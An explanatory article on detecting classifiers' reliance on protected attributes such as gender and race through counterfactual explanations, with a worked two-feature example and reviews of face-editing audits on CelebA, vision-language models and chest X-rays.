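# Counterfactual explanations of a classifier's reliance on protected attributes learned from training data

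## How a classifier comes to depend on a protected attribute

A classifier is a computer model that assigns a label to an input, such as "smiling" or "not smiling" to a photograph of a face, or "will repay" to a loan application. It learns from labelled examples, and it can come to rely on anything that correlates with the label in those examples, including people's gender, age and skin colour, even when nobody told it to use them. One way to detect this reliance is with counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to differ for the classifier to give another answer. Sometimes the difference involves a trait that should have played no part.

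In *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, Singla, Pollack and Chen (2020) trained a smile classifier on celebrity photographs in which every smiling face was a man's. A second model then redrew faces in small steps, each raising the classifier's confidence that the person was smiling. As a woman's face gained a smile, it also turned into a man's. The link between smiling and gender was a planted correlation, meaning that the researchers had put it in the training photographs on purpose so that they would know beforehand what a working method should find.

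### Labels, proxies and reliance

The label is what the classifier learns to predict, here "smiling". A protected attribute is a trait, such as gender, race or age, that should not affect the decision, either because a law forbids it or because the person auditing the classifier thinks it shouldn't. A proxy is a feature the classifier may use that carries information about the protected attribute. For example, a home address can carry information about race.

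A classifier relies on a protected attribute if its output changes when we change the attribute, or the features that carry information about it, and hold everything else fixed. This definition describes only the classifier's behaviour. Whether a particular reliance breaks a law depends on facts outside the model.

Reliance also differs from unequal error rates, which many fairness audits measure. In *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*, for example, Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky (2020) compare false negative rates, the share of people with an attribute whom the classifier misses, between men and women. A gap between these rates can arise without any reliance on gender. If the photographs of one group are blurrier, a classifier that responds only to mouths will still miss more smiles in that group. High accuracy, in turn, is weak evidence that a classifier does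 not rely on gender. In *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, Park and He (2026) point out that a model can accurately reproduce its labels along with the gendered associations in them.

The standard definition of a counterfactual explanation comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. Such an explanation states that the model returned a score because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned a different score if those variables had had other values and all the rest had stayed constant. Their example is a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that £45,000 would have brought an offer. Many changes would flip a decision, so they look for a small one, which they describe, borrowing from philosophy, as the "closest possible world" in which the outcome is different. In practice a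 computer searches for an altered input x′ that makes this sum small:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the classifier, y′ is the desired output, and d measures the distance between the original input x and the altered one. The first term pulls the output towards y′, the second keeps the altered input close to x, and the search raises λ until the output is close enough to y′.

Wachter and colleagues had in mind an applicant who wants to know what to do next time. A counterfactual that changes the applicant's race is worthless as advice, but it shows an auditor that the classifier depends on race. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, note that when some of the changes their software suggests involve race or gender, those changes expose a bias in the model. They add that a counterfactual is always true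 of the model under study, because it reports the model's actual output. Methods that explain a complicated model by fitting a simpler one to it can only approximate the original model's behavior.

### CelebA

Most of the experiments on images use CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs that Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) assembled in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*. It contains 202,599 images of 10,177 people, according to *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022). A professional labelling company marked every image for forty yes-or-no attributes, including eyeglasses, blond hair, "Smiling", "Young", "Attractive" and "Male". Auditors can use it to test whether a smile classifier relies on gender, because every image has a label for both.

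The labels, though, are judgements made by particular people. *Fairness GAN* (2018) repeats a description of the labellers as 50 paid men and women between 20 and 30, recruited in mainland China over three months. Park and He note that the documentation gives little information about how the labellers settled doubtful cases or how consistently they applied the categories, so they treat "Male" as a record of how a stranger classified someone's appearance. The label does not record how the person identifies.

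Label quality varies considerably between attributes. Ramaswamy and colleagues looked through examples of 26 attributes and dropped six, including straight hair, big lips and oval face, because they often could not tell the positive examples from the negative ones. For another six, including "Young" and "Attractive", the label seemed to depend on the person's perceived gender. Men labelled "Young", for example, looked much older than women with the same label. The labels for the remaining fourteen, including "Smiling", were reasonably reliable. These differences matter when interpreting an audit, because a classifier that applies different standards of youth to men and women may simply be reproducing the labellers' judgements.

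Many attributes in CelebA correlate with gender. Across the full set, Park and He measured a correlation of −0.79 between "Male" and wearing lipstick and −0.67 between "Male" and heavy makeup. *Human-interpretable model explainability on high-dimensional data* (2020) found that a neural network trained to predict "Attractive" responded to gender more than to any other attribute examined. The paper attributes this to the labels, since women in CelebA are more than twice as likely as men to be labelled "Attractive". *Latent Imitator* (2023) found that a smile classifier trained on CelebA tends to favour women, whereas the correlation planted in the opening example linked smiles to men.

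### An example with two features

A classifier trained to detect one attribute, such as smiling, may come to rely on another that often appears with it. Ramaswamy and colleagues give the example of hats and glasses. People often wear a hat and sunglasses together outdoors and take both off inside, so the two tend to appear together in photographs. A classifier trained to detect hats may therefore come to rely on glasses, because doing so raises its accuracy on most of the training examples. It then has trouble detecting a hat on someone without glasses.

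A small artificial case shows the arithmetic. Let the label Y be +1 for a smile and −1 for none, and let the group A be +1 for men and −1 for women, with both values of each equally common. In the training data Y and A agree in 90% of cases, which makes their correlation 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The classifier sees neither Y nor A. It sees two measurements:

- x1 = Y plus random noise of variance 1. Think of the shape of the mouth.
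- x2 = A plus random noise of variance 0.25. Think of the rest of the face.

The second measurement is less noisy, which is realistic. The system that Liu and colleagues built for CelebA got "Male" right 98% of the time and "Smiling" 92%.

The linear rule that predicts Y with the smallest squared error multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the two products and predicts "smiling" if the sum is positive. Only the ratio of the weights affects the prediction, so we can set the weight of x1 to 1. In this set-up, each weight is proportional to the feature's average among smiling faces divided by its variance among smiling faces. (Unsmiling faces have the same variance, and their average has the opposite sign.) For x1 the average and variance are both 1, which gives a weight of 1. For x2 the average is 0.8, because most smiling faces are men's. Variation in group among smiling faces contributes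 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 to the variance of x2, and the noise contributes 0.25. The weight of x2 is therefore 0.8/0.61, or about 1.31.

So the rule gives more weight to the face's gender than to its mouth, even though the task is about mouths. The fitting worked correctly. If the noise is normally distributed, the rule is right in about 92% of cases, compared with 84% for x1 alone, so anyone who selects models by accuracy would choose the rule.

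The correlation does all of the work, as one can see by changing it. At 70% agreement the weight of x2 falls to 0.37. At 50%, where knowing the group tells one nothing about the smile, it is 0. At 100%, the situation in which every smiling face is a man's and every unsmiling one a woman's, it is 4. (Strictly, x1 carries some information about the group too, since men smile more often in these data. But it carries it only by way of the smile, and responding to smiles is what the classifier is for.)

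The rule's 92% accuracy is uneven across cases. It is right 97% of the time when smile and group agree, as for smiling men and unsmiling women, but only 40% of the time for smiling women and unsmiling men, which is worse than chance. In a population where men and women smile equally often, its accuracy drops to 69%, while a rule that used only the mouth would still be right 84% of the time.

The same example shows that reliance on gender is different from a gap in error rates. By symmetry, the rule errs equally often on men and women, about 8% each, so an auditor who compares only accuracy by gender will see no difference. The gap appears in the false negatives, because the rule misses 3% of smiling men and 60% of smiling women. Error rates can also differ without reliance. If the agreement is 50%, so that x2 has no weight, and the noise in x1 has variance 4 for women instead of 1, the rule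 errs on 31% of women and 16% of men even though it does not rely on the group feature at all.

### What the nearest counterfactual looks like

A typical unsmiling woman is at the point (−1, −1). Her score is −1 − 1.31 = −2.31, well on the "not smiling" side. The decision boundary is the line x1 + 1.31·x2 = 0. The shortest path to it is perpendicular, so x2 moves by 1.31 for every 1 that x1 moves, and the path ends at about (−0.15, 0.11). The group feature has changed sign but the smile feature is still negative, so the woman has become slightly male, with a mouth that still looks more unsmiling than not. This is a small-scale version of the opening example. With 50% agreement in the training data, the nearest boundary point would be (0, −1), and only the mouth would have changed.

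However, which change is shortest depends on how distance is measured. If distance is the sum of the absolute changes in the two features, rather than the straight-line distance, the nearest boundary point is (−1, 0.76), where the group feature has changed and the mouth has not. If each change is measured in standard deviations of its feature, 1.41 for x1 and 1.12 for x2, the nearest point is about (0.11, −0.09), where the mouth has crossed zero but the group feature has not. The classifier, including its weight of 1.31, is the same in all three calculations.

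Wachter and colleagues rightly conclude that, with the distance measures they use, a counterfactual that changes a person's race shows that the treatment of that person depends on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show whether the treatment depends on race, because one counterfactual reveals only some of the facts on which a decision depends. They saw this in a network trained to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. The counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white, while those for white students left race unchanged, even though the same network, with the same dependence on race, made the predictions for both groups.

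### Why deleting the attribute does not help

A classifier can rely on a protected attribute even if it is never given that attribute. In the two-feature example, the rule relies on gender although A was not an input.

When the rule can use A directly, x2 becomes useless because it is only a noisy copy of A.

| Inputs | Agreement of Y and A | Weight of x1 | Weight of x2 | Weight of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
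| x1, x2 and A | 90% | 1 | 0 | 2.22 |
| x1 and x2 | 90% | 1 | 1.31 | not an input |
| x1 and x2 | 50% | 1 | 0 | not an input |

Deleting the protected attribute A from the training data shifts its weight to the proxy. The weight becomes slightly smaller because the proxy is noisy, and harder to spot because no column is named "gender" anymore.

In this example one could delete x2 as well, but a real dataset seldom has one conspicuous proxy to remove. Suppose the classifier instead had a hundred features, each equal to A plus independent noise of variance 25. Each correlates with the group at only about 0.2, and few auditors would object to any one of them, but their average measures the group exactly as well as x2 did. A photograph of a face is an extreme case. Each of its thousands of pixels carries almost no information about gender, but together they are nearly always enough to identify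 it.

*Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra, 2022) distinguishes direct from induced discrimination, terms that describe the two rows of the table with 90% agreement. Direct discrimination is an unfair influence of the protected attribute on the decision. The paper defines it through a controlled effect, which is the change in the decision when the attribute is switched from one value to another and all other features are held fixed. Induced discrimination arises when a new model changes the influence of another feature associated with the protected attribute, compared with the decision process it replaces. Removing the protected attribute can eliminate direct discrimination but cause induced discrimination.

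The running example is an interest rate on loans. A prejudiced clerk sets the rate at a base level, minus the applicant's relative salary, minus a term for race that favours white applicants. A bank then trains a model on the clerk's past decisions. If race is among the inputs, the model learns the clerk's formula. If the bank removes race first, as the law may require, the model learns to subtract from the base level the relative salary and r times a code for the applicant's neighbourhood, where r is the correlation between neighbourhood and race. The model therefore uses the neighbourhood, which the clerk never did, and relies on it more when the city is more segregated. Banks once got the same result by refusing loans to whole districts, a practice known as redlining.

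The clerk's decisions in the loan example were already prejudiced, so the model learns the prejudice from its labels. The smile labels were correct, but an uneven sample was enough to make the classifier depend on the protected attribute. Deleting that attribute does not solve the problem in either case.

In simulations with artificial data, Grabowicz and colleagues raised the correlation between one ordinary feature and the protected attribute from 0 to 1 and trained models without the attribute. The feature's influence on the predictions rose with the correlation. To prevent this, they train the model with the protected attribute, so that it learns the attribute's influence separately from that of the proxies, and then average the output over the attribute's values so that the attribute no longer affects anyone's result. Applied to the first row of the table, this leaves a rule with weight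 1 on x1 and 0 on x2. Accuracy on data like the training data falls from about 91% for the rule that uses A to 84%, and the bank or laboratory has to hold the protected attribute during training.

One can test whether an image classifier relies on an attribute without first settling what causes what outside the model. An objection is that Grabowicz and colleagues assume that the features influence the decision, as a salary influences a loan, whereas in an image the smile causes the pixels. But they also remark that a model is always causal with respect to its own predictions, even when it is wrong about the world, because changing its inputs changes its output. Reliance is a property of this relation between the model's inputs and its output.

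### From two features to photographs

In the two-feature example, one could move a point towards the boundary and see what had changed. This doesn't work with photographs, because the smallest change that flips an image classifier is usually a set of pixel adjustments too small for people to see. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues explained that such altered images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images, and concluded that counterfactuals were not yet a reliable way to explain how photographs are classified.

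The usual solution to this is a generator, a model that produces realistic inputs, in this case faces. A generator builds each face from a list of internal coordinates. A small step in the space of these coordinates, called the latent space, makes a small, realistic change to the picture. *xGEMs* (Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues, 2018) finds the coordinates that correspond to a given photograph and shifts them until the classifier's answer changes. Each step produces a picture of a plausible face, so a person can see what changed.

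Inspecting thousands of pictures by eye is impractical, so researchers add an attribute detector, a second classifier that predicts whether, say, the gender of the face changed. Papers often call it an oracle, which overstates its reliability. The detector and the image generator both learn from data and can bring in correlations of their own. Ramaswamy and colleagues show a generator in which the simplest way of adding glasses to a face also adds a hat, because the two occurred together in its training photographs. This is called entanglement, and it can make a classifier appear to rely on a protected attribute when it does not.

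A researcher can use these tools to change three things, each of which the two-feature rule illustrates. An attribute counterfactual changes one attribute of the input to see whether the predicted label changes. Changing the unsmiling woman at (−1, −1) to an unsmiling man at (−1, +1) raises the score from −2.31 to 0.31, so the rule predicts a smile even though the mouth is the same. A label counterfactual changes the input until the predicted label changes, to see which attributes change with it. The move to (−0.15, 0.11) and the face in the opening example were both label counterfactuals. A training-data counterfactual leaves the input alone and changes the training examples, to see how the resulting classifier would differ. Cutting the agreement from 90% to 50% was a change of this kind, and it reduced the weight of x2 from 1.31 to 0. *Plausible Counterfactuals* (2020) describes an example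 with real photographs. After the faces produced for a gender classifier repeatedly differed from the originals in hair colour, the experimenters removed every blonde woman from the training set and retrained the classifier.

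## Changing one attribute and watching the label

To test whether a smile classifier relies on makeup, one could photograph people with and without makeup, keeping their expression exactly the same, and compare the classifier's outputs. A generator can produce the second image from the first. In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) used a generator to add makeup, remove beards and change the apparent age of faces, and recorded how these edits affected the outputs of a smile classifier trained on CelebA.

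### Finding a direction for an attribute

Denton and colleagues generated images with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which they trained on CelebA faces of 128 by 128 pixels. The generator learns to turn a latent code z, a point in its latent space given by 128 numbers, into a realistic image G(z). It is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real photographs.

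No single number in the code represents makeup, so the researchers had to find the combination of numbers that does. CelebA photographs have attribute labels but no codes. To estimate the codes, the researchers trained a network called an encoder on generated images, which have known codes but no labels. They then applied it to the labelled photographs. For each attribute, this gave them 800 codes for faces that have it and 800 for faces that do not.

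A linear classifier then separates the two sets of codes with a flat boundary, the many-dimensional counterpart of the line in the two-feature example. The direction perpendicular to this boundary, scaled to length 1, is the attribute direction d. Moving a code parallel to the boundary leaves the separator's score unchanged, while moving it along d changes the score as fast as possible. The edited face is

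G(z + λd), with λ between −1 and 1.

A positive λ adds the attribute and a negative λ removes it.

The separator uses anything that distinguishes the two sets. If the faces with makeup smiled more often than those without, d would point partly towards a smile, and the smile classifier's output could change because the edit had changed the smile. Denton and colleagues therefore made smiles equally common in both sets. They also balanced the sets by the "Male" label, to weaken the correlation between makeup, beards and other features associated with gender.

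### Measuring the response

Let f(x) be the classifier's score for an image, between 0 and 1. The score sensitivity is the average change in the score when the code moves by d:

E[f(G(z + d)) − f(G(z))]

E stands for the average over many random codes. The classification sensitivity uses the final answer y(x) instead, which is 1 ("smiling") if the score is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise:

E[y(G(z + d)) − y(G(z))]

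If "smiling" counts as 1 and "not smiling" as 0, the average change in the label equals the share of faces that switch to "smiling" minus the share that switch away from it. A value near zero can mean that few labels changed or that flips in the two directions cancelled out. Denton and colleagues therefore also count separately how many of the faces first classified as not smiling switch to "smiling" and how many of those first classified as smiling switch to "not smiling".

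The two-feature rule from the previous section shows how these measures differ. Switching the group raises every woman's score by 2.62, as it did for the unsmiling woman in that section. The label changes from "not smiling" to "smiling" for about 58% of the women and never changes in the other direction, so the classification sensitivity is 0.58. Among the women the rule had classified as not smiling, the label changes for 62%. All these figures would be 0 for a rule that used only the mouth.

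*Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces* (Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues, 2022) defines similar counts that also depend on whether the face originally had the attribute. Sufficiency is how often adding the attribute changes the label to the favourable one, among images that had neither the attribute nor that label. Necessity is how often removing the attribute changes the label to the unfavourable one, among images that had both the attribute and the favourable label.

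### What moved the smile score

Moving a face along the direction for youth, blond hair, stubble or heavy makeup changed the smile classifier's score, although the mouths looked nearly identical to the researchers. The change was roughly proportional to λ. Effects were larger, and differed more between attributes, for faces with starting scores between 0.3 and 0.7, so an average over all faces understates how much an attribute matters in borderline cases. The paper is a proof of concept and plots the effects without tabulating them. Its main result is that these features affect the score at all.

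To check whether the classifier's answers vary at random across latent space, the researchers took pairs of generated faces that it classified as smiling and generated new faces from points on the line between their latent codes. The classifier also classified 98% of these new faces as smiling, and the same test with unsmiling faces gave the same result.

On real photographs, the classifier missed 4% of smiles on faces with heavy makeup and 10% on faces without it. Such a gap can arise even if the classifier doesn't rely on makeup, for instance if women, who wear most of the makeup, smile differently from men. Editing the makeup in an image can show whether the classifier relies on it, but only if the edit changes nothing else. Denton and colleagues report that edits along the makeup direction sometimes altered hair and beards as well. They propose asking people to compare each pair of images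 and say what differs, but they checked their own edits by looking at random examples.

### Attributes that depend on other attributes

Changing one attribute while holding everything else fixed can produce an unrealistic image. Hair tends to turn grey with age, so a face that ages while its hair stays the same is not a realistic picture of that person when older. Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, address this by adding a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each attribute to the attributes it affects.

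Their generator receives the attributes as a separate input, next to the latent code. To make a counterfactual, an encoder first infers the code z from the image x and its attributes a, so that z holds what the attributes leave out, such as the pose. The program then sets the chosen attribute to its new value and ignores any arrows that lead into it, so that giving someone grey hair does not make them older. Next it follows the arrows that lead out and updates every attribute further down. Finally the generator draws the new image from the old code and the updated attributes a′:

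x′ = G(E(x, a), a′)

The researchers draw the arrows themselves. How strongly one attribute affects another comes from the training data.

One study tested a classifier that predicts the CelebA label "Attractive", using 10,000 test images. Because the encoder and generator do not reproduce a photograph perfectly, the study compared each counterfactual with the reconstructed image instead of the original. It measured bias as the share of images whose label switches to "attractive" minus the share whose label switches away from it, which Denton calls classification sensitivity.

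| Change to the image | Labels that flipped | Share of flips towards "attractive" | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black hair | 10.3% | 58.6% | 0.018 |
| Black hair and pale skin | 18.0% | 93.7% | 0.158 |
| Blond hair | 11.5% | 41.3% | −0.020 |
| Blond hair and pale skin | 15.5% | 73.8% | 0.073 |
| Brown hair | 9.9% | 70.4% | 0.041 |
| Brown hair and pale skin | 18.6% | 94.2% | 0.164 |
| Higher brightness | 19.2% | 49.8% | −0.001 |

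In this test pale skin always came with a change of hair colour, so the only way to estimate its effect is to compare rows. Adding pale skin raises the bias by 0.14 for black hair, 0.09 for blond and 0.12 for brown. These differences are approximate because Dash and colleagues left out images that already had the attribute being tested, so the rows do not cover exactly the same faces. For blond hair with pale skin, they also report opposite directions in their text and tables. In a separate ranking of attributes, pale skin did most to make the classifier label a face "attractive", and baldness did most to prevent it.

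Brightening the whole picture flipped more labels than any other change, about one in five, but almost equally in both directions, so the bias stayed at zero. This suggests that the effect of pale skin is not just an effect of lighter pixels. It also shows that a classifier can have zero bias even when the change alters the output for many individuals. Counterfactual fairness requires the output for each individual to stay the same, so zero bias is not enough to satisfy it, contrary to what Dash and colleagues argue.

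The causal graph does not affect the results in the table, because hair colour and skin tone have arrows to the image but not to each other. It does affect the experiment on age, where "Young" has arrows to grey hair, a receding hairline and eyeglasses. Making young faces old gave a bias of −0.136, and making old faces young gave 0.087. Both figures include any effect of the glasses and the grey hair, so they can be used to judge whether the classifier disfavours people who look old, but not whether it responds to wrinkles. The results also depend on the arrows being correct, as Dash and colleagues acknowledge.

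To reduce the bias, the researchers trained the classifier further with a penalty on the squared difference between its outputs for an image and for the counterfactual. The bias towards pale skin fell from 0.159 to 0.032 with black hair and from 0.154 to 0.012 with brown hair. With blond hair it went from 0.077 to −0.041. Accuracy barely changed, from 82.6% to 82.3%. But the same method produced the counterfactuals for both the penalty and the test, so the classifier may have learned to ignore this generator's version of pale skin and still respond to real differences in skin tone.

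### Matched faces checked by people

Dash and colleagues also asked 66 people to pick out the edited image in each of ten pairs. They got 5.15 right on average, about what guessing would give. The edits therefore looked realistic, but a realistic edit can still change more than the intended attribute.

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, had people check this. They studied classifiers that predict gender, so gender is the label, and mainly asked whether skin colour affects the errors. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had tested commercial gender classifiers on portraits of members of parliament from Africa and Scandinavia and found by far the most errors on dark-skinned women. Balakrishnan and colleagues trained two classifiers, which showed the same pattern on a replica of that portrait collection.

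The researchers then built a set of matched faces. Annotators rated 5,000 generated faces, and the researchers fitted attribute directions to these ratings. They adjusted each direction so that moving along it would not change the score of any other attribute's separator. Before this adjustment, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine. They used the adjusted directions to produce 1,000 groups of eight faces, one for each combination of light or dark skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance.

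Five people rated every face on each of several attributes, including age, makeup, facial hair and how fake the image looked. The two rounds produced about half a million ratings. When the generator was meant to produce a woman but the raters saw a man, the researchers counted the face as a man. They discarded children, teenagers and faces that looked fake or ambiguous, which left 5,335 images. They then used a regression to estimate how much each attribute contributed to the classifiers' errors when the others stayed the same.

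Skin colour had a negligible effect. Gender, hair length, facial hair, makeup and age all mattered, and both classifiers made more errors on women with short hair. Balakrishnan and colleagues think this explains the earlier result, because almost none of the light-skinned women in the parliamentary portraits had short hair, so errors caused by short hair looked like errors caused by dark skin. If they are right, developers should add more short-haired women and long-haired men of every skin colour to the training data. If dark skin did cause the errors, developers should add more dark-skinned women instead.

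However, the ratings could correct only for changes that the raters were asked about. Lengthening a man's hair often added a beard, which the raters recorded. Turning a dark-skinned man into a woman tended to add earrings, which they were not asked to rate. If the classifiers use earrings as a sign of a woman, the earrings made dark-skinned women easier to classify and could have hidden a real effect of skin colour.

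Face recognition systems decide whether two pictures show the same person, so extending the approach to them requires people to judge pairs of faces as well. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) describes such a test of three public models, with 48,000 pairs of synthetic images and 555,000 human annotations.

### Whether race and gender can change on their own

Some scholars object to asking how a classifier would treat the same person if only that person's race were different, which is the question that editing a face to look like another race seems to answer. Denton and colleagues cite a 2019 law review article by Issa Kohler-Hausmann on the dangers of counterfactual thinking about racial discrimination, and a tutorial by Emanuel Moss. In their summary, the objection is that such tests rest on a misunderstanding of how race operates in society and on the wrong assumption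 that groups like race and gender can have counterfactual effects.

An editor who turns a picture of a Black woman into a picture of "the same woman, but white" has to decide whether to change her hair texture, hairstyle and jewellery along with her skin tone. Changing only her skin tone tests only whether the classifier relies on skin tone. If the editor changes everything that people associate with race, the edit depends on someone's idea of what white women look like, and it is hard to say in what sense she is still the same woman.

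Denton and colleagues reply that they edit observable facial features, not group membership. A beard may correlate strongly with gender, but in their view it neither constitutes gender nor follows from it. They also decline to edit CelebA's "Male" attribute. They write that doing so would only change a set of features commonly read as signs of gender, within the narrow range seen among celebrities. Publishing the results could also reinforce the idea that men and women ought to look that way.

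This answers the objection as literally stated. An auditor can ask whether the smile score changes when a face gains a beard without first settling what gender is. A change can also show that the classifier relies on gender, because reliance, as defined earlier, requires only that the output respond to features that carry information about the attribute. It does not show that the classifier would have treated a particular woman differently had she been a man, but the auditor does not need to claim that.

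In practice, though, Denton's group did not keep visible features and social categories separate. They edited "Young", a label that Ramaswamy and colleagues found seems to depend on perceived gender. Their makeup direction sometimes also changed beards and hair length, much like the bundled edit they had refused to make. They also used the "Male" label to balance the examples they used to fit the directions.

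Balakrishnan and colleagues edit gender, but they define it as what a casual observer reports seeing. Their faces are synthetic, so there is no actual gender for the observer to get wrong. This definition suits the purpose because a classifier has only appearance to go on, but it leaves open which features should stay fixed. Their experiment supports the claim that skin colour made little difference among faces with the same hair length. For anyone who regards hairstyle as part of how race appears in a photograph, matching hair length removes part of the effect of race. The experiment therefore does not support the broader claim that race made little difference, and in the parliamentary portraits errors were more common for dark-skinned women.

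### Vision-language models

Auditors now apply the same kind of edit to vision-language models, which take a picture and a written question and answer in words. They no longer need to search a latent space for a direction, because image editors accept written instructions. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) started from 48 photographs of people in six occupations. They instructed an image editor to turn each person into a man and a woman of each of five races, leaving the clothing, pose, expression and background alone, which gave 480 images. The average pixel difference was 0.141 inside the face and 0.022 outside it, so the edits were mostly confined to the face. About 12% of the edited faces had a different expression from most versions of the same photograph.

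The clearest differences appeared when a model compared two versions of a photograph and chose the person who seemed to have the higher income. In 79% of the pairings between groups, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same group more than 90% of the time. It usually chose White men over other groups, and other groups over Black women. But the prompt instructed the model to approximate how people in society might judge others, even if the judgement was a stereotype. A model that has learned the stereotype and follows the instruction will give these answers, whether or not it would treat the two people differently in a real decision.

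In a more realistic task, the model acted as a hiring manager and recommended a salary from a portrait and a short biography. Chen and colleagues paired every portrait with 50 biographies for the occupation, 24,000 combinations in all, and conclude that changing only the face can shift the salary. However, the effect was not always statistically significant. Across all occupations, race had a significant effect for Meta's Llama 3.2 (p < 0.001) but not for OpenAI's GPT-5 (p = 0.055) or Gemini (p = 0.47), and gender had no significant effect for any of the three. Opposite effects in different occupations can cancel out when the occupations are pooled. For Gemini, race had a significant effect on the salaries of cooks, nurses and teachers.

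The choice of image editor also matters. For twelve of the photographs, Chen and colleagues made a second set of images with another company's editor and asked the models to pick a salary bracket for each person. For Gemini, the race gap went in the same direction in both sets in every comparison. For GPT-5 and for Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, it did so in only half of the comparisons, which is no better than chance. Some disagreement is expected with so few photographs. But editors also differ in how they make a face look Black or Asian, so two editors may in effect test different attributes. Editors can also treat groups unequally. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) reports more unintended changes in pictures of men, especially dark-skinned men.

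*GeoBiaset* (Niccoli, Dani and colleagues, 2026) tests models that guess where a photograph was taken, a task in which the person in the picture should not matter. The researchers inserted people of seven apparent races into 329 scenes, and continent-level accuracy fell by 16% to 47%, depending on the model. This drop measures the effect of adding a person, not the effect of race, because the comparison is with the same scene without anyone in it.

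GeoCLIP's accuracy fell 26.6 points, from 81.9% on the original pictures to 55.3% on the versions with an inserted person. When the researchers blacked out the area covered by the person in both versions, accuracy was 73.4% on the originals and 72.7% on the edited pictures. So 8.5 points of the loss came from covering part of the scene and 0.7 from accidental changes to the background. Blurring the face recovered 8.4 of the remaining 17.4 points, and the researchers attribute the other 9.0 to the rest of the person, such as clothing and visible skin.

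Even the 8.4 points could reflect an effect of faces in general rather than race. Comparing groups gives better evidence about race. Blurring the face raised accuracy by 11.7 points when the inserted person looked Latino and by 8.8 when the person looked Black, but by only 1.7 when the person looked white. If faces were just a distraction, blurring them should help about equally for every group.

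Niccoli and colleagues also count how often a guess moves into the region they associate with the inserted person's race. This happened in 16% to 24% of the eligible cases for the general-purpose models and in more than 28% for the specialised ones. Some of these moves would happen by chance, since inserting anyone scatters the guesses. Isolating the effect of race would require knowing how often inserting a person of another race into the same scene moves the guess to the same region.

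### Medical images

An attribute such as age can be relevant to a medical diagnosis, but a classifier should not use it as a substitute for signs of the disease. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) tests for this with chest X-rays. For each patient, a generator produces sixteen versions of the image, covering both sexes at eight ages from 20 to 90. A causal graph lists sex, age, race, lung size and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) as the causes of the image's appearance. Like the mouth in the smile example, the fluid has to stay the same while the patient's sex or age changes.

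The researchers audited classifiers trained on data with a planted correlation. To link sex to the disease, they removed 80%, 90% or 95% of the men with the disease and of the women without it. If the four groups were equally large beforehand, 83%, 91% or 95% of the remaining cases are women with the disease or men without it, so the middle version is almost as lopsided as the two-feature example. To link age to the disease, they removed young patients with the disease and old patients without it more often than others. The test images contain equal numbers of men and women, and the disease is equally common in both sexes and in three age groups. A working audit should find that these classifiers respond to sex or age.

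People can check by eye whether an edit to a face succeeded, but race is much harder to see in a medical scan, so researchers use an attribute detector. *AI alignment in medical imaging* trained one on 5,000 real images, half from each of two self-identified racial groups, to tell the groups apart. It then edited images from one group to match the other and measured how much worse the detector did at separating the edited images from real images of the second group. A large drop in performance means that the edit removed the signs of race that the detector had learned to use. Checking that the signs of disease survived the edit requires a separate test.

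## Pushing the label and watching which attributes change

An attribute counterfactual can test only the attributes someone has thought of, but a label counterfactual can reveal others, because the program may change anything in the face that helps flip the label.

The classifier has to give the new image the other label, but the image should also look real and resemble the original. These aims can conflict, and the methods differ mainly in how they balance them and in which generator they use.

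### Searching an autoencoder's latent space

An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder E turns an image x into latent coordinates z, and the decoder turns the coordinates back into an image, so it can serve as the generator G. In the method called xGEMs, Joshi and colleagues start from the coordinates of a photograph and look for new coordinates that make this sum small:

L(x, G(z)) + λ·ℓ(f(G(z)), y′)

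L measures how much the redrawn image differs from the original, and ℓ measures how far the classifier f is from giving the desired label y′. The formula is close to the one Wachter and colleagues used, but the search changes z instead of the pixels. At each step the program computes the gradient of the sum, which is the direction in latent space in which the sum rises fastest, and moves z slightly in the opposite direction. The counterfactual is the image at which the label switches.

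A toy example shows why searching in latent space matters. All the data lie on a parabola, and the classifier's decision boundary is a straight line. A search that can change both coordinates freely may leave the parabola to reach the line. The latent search has to follow the curve, because the generator produces only points on it. This restriction also limits what the method can find, since the search can never show that a classifier relies on beards if the autoencoder cannot generate them.

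Joshi and colleagues studied classifiers that distinguish black hair from blond in CelebA photographs. They trained one on photographs in which everyone with black hair was a man and everyone with blond hair was a woman. Its counterfactuals changed gender more often than those of a classifier trained on all the black-haired and blond people in CelebA.

### Going past the decision boundary

Latent Shift, a method from Joseph Paul Cohen and colleagues, replaces the search with a single step. It computes the gradient of the classifier's score once, at the original image, and moves along it:

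z′ = z − λ·∂f(G(z))/∂z

A positive λ lowers the score and a negative λ raises it. The formula has no term that keeps the image close to the original, so the size of the change depends only on λ and the gradient. The user can generate images for a series of λ values that continues well past the decision boundary. These images increasingly exaggerate whatever the classifier uses.

In the two-feature rule, the mouth feature and the group feature can serve as the latent coordinates, with the unsmiling woman at (−1, −1) again as the starting point. The gradient of her score is (1, 1.31), so following it raises the group feature by 1.31 for every rise of 1 in the mouth feature. The path crosses the boundary at (−0.15, 0.11), where both changes are hard to see. At three times that distance it reaches (1.55, 2.34), an exaggerated version of the average smiling man, who is at (1, 1).

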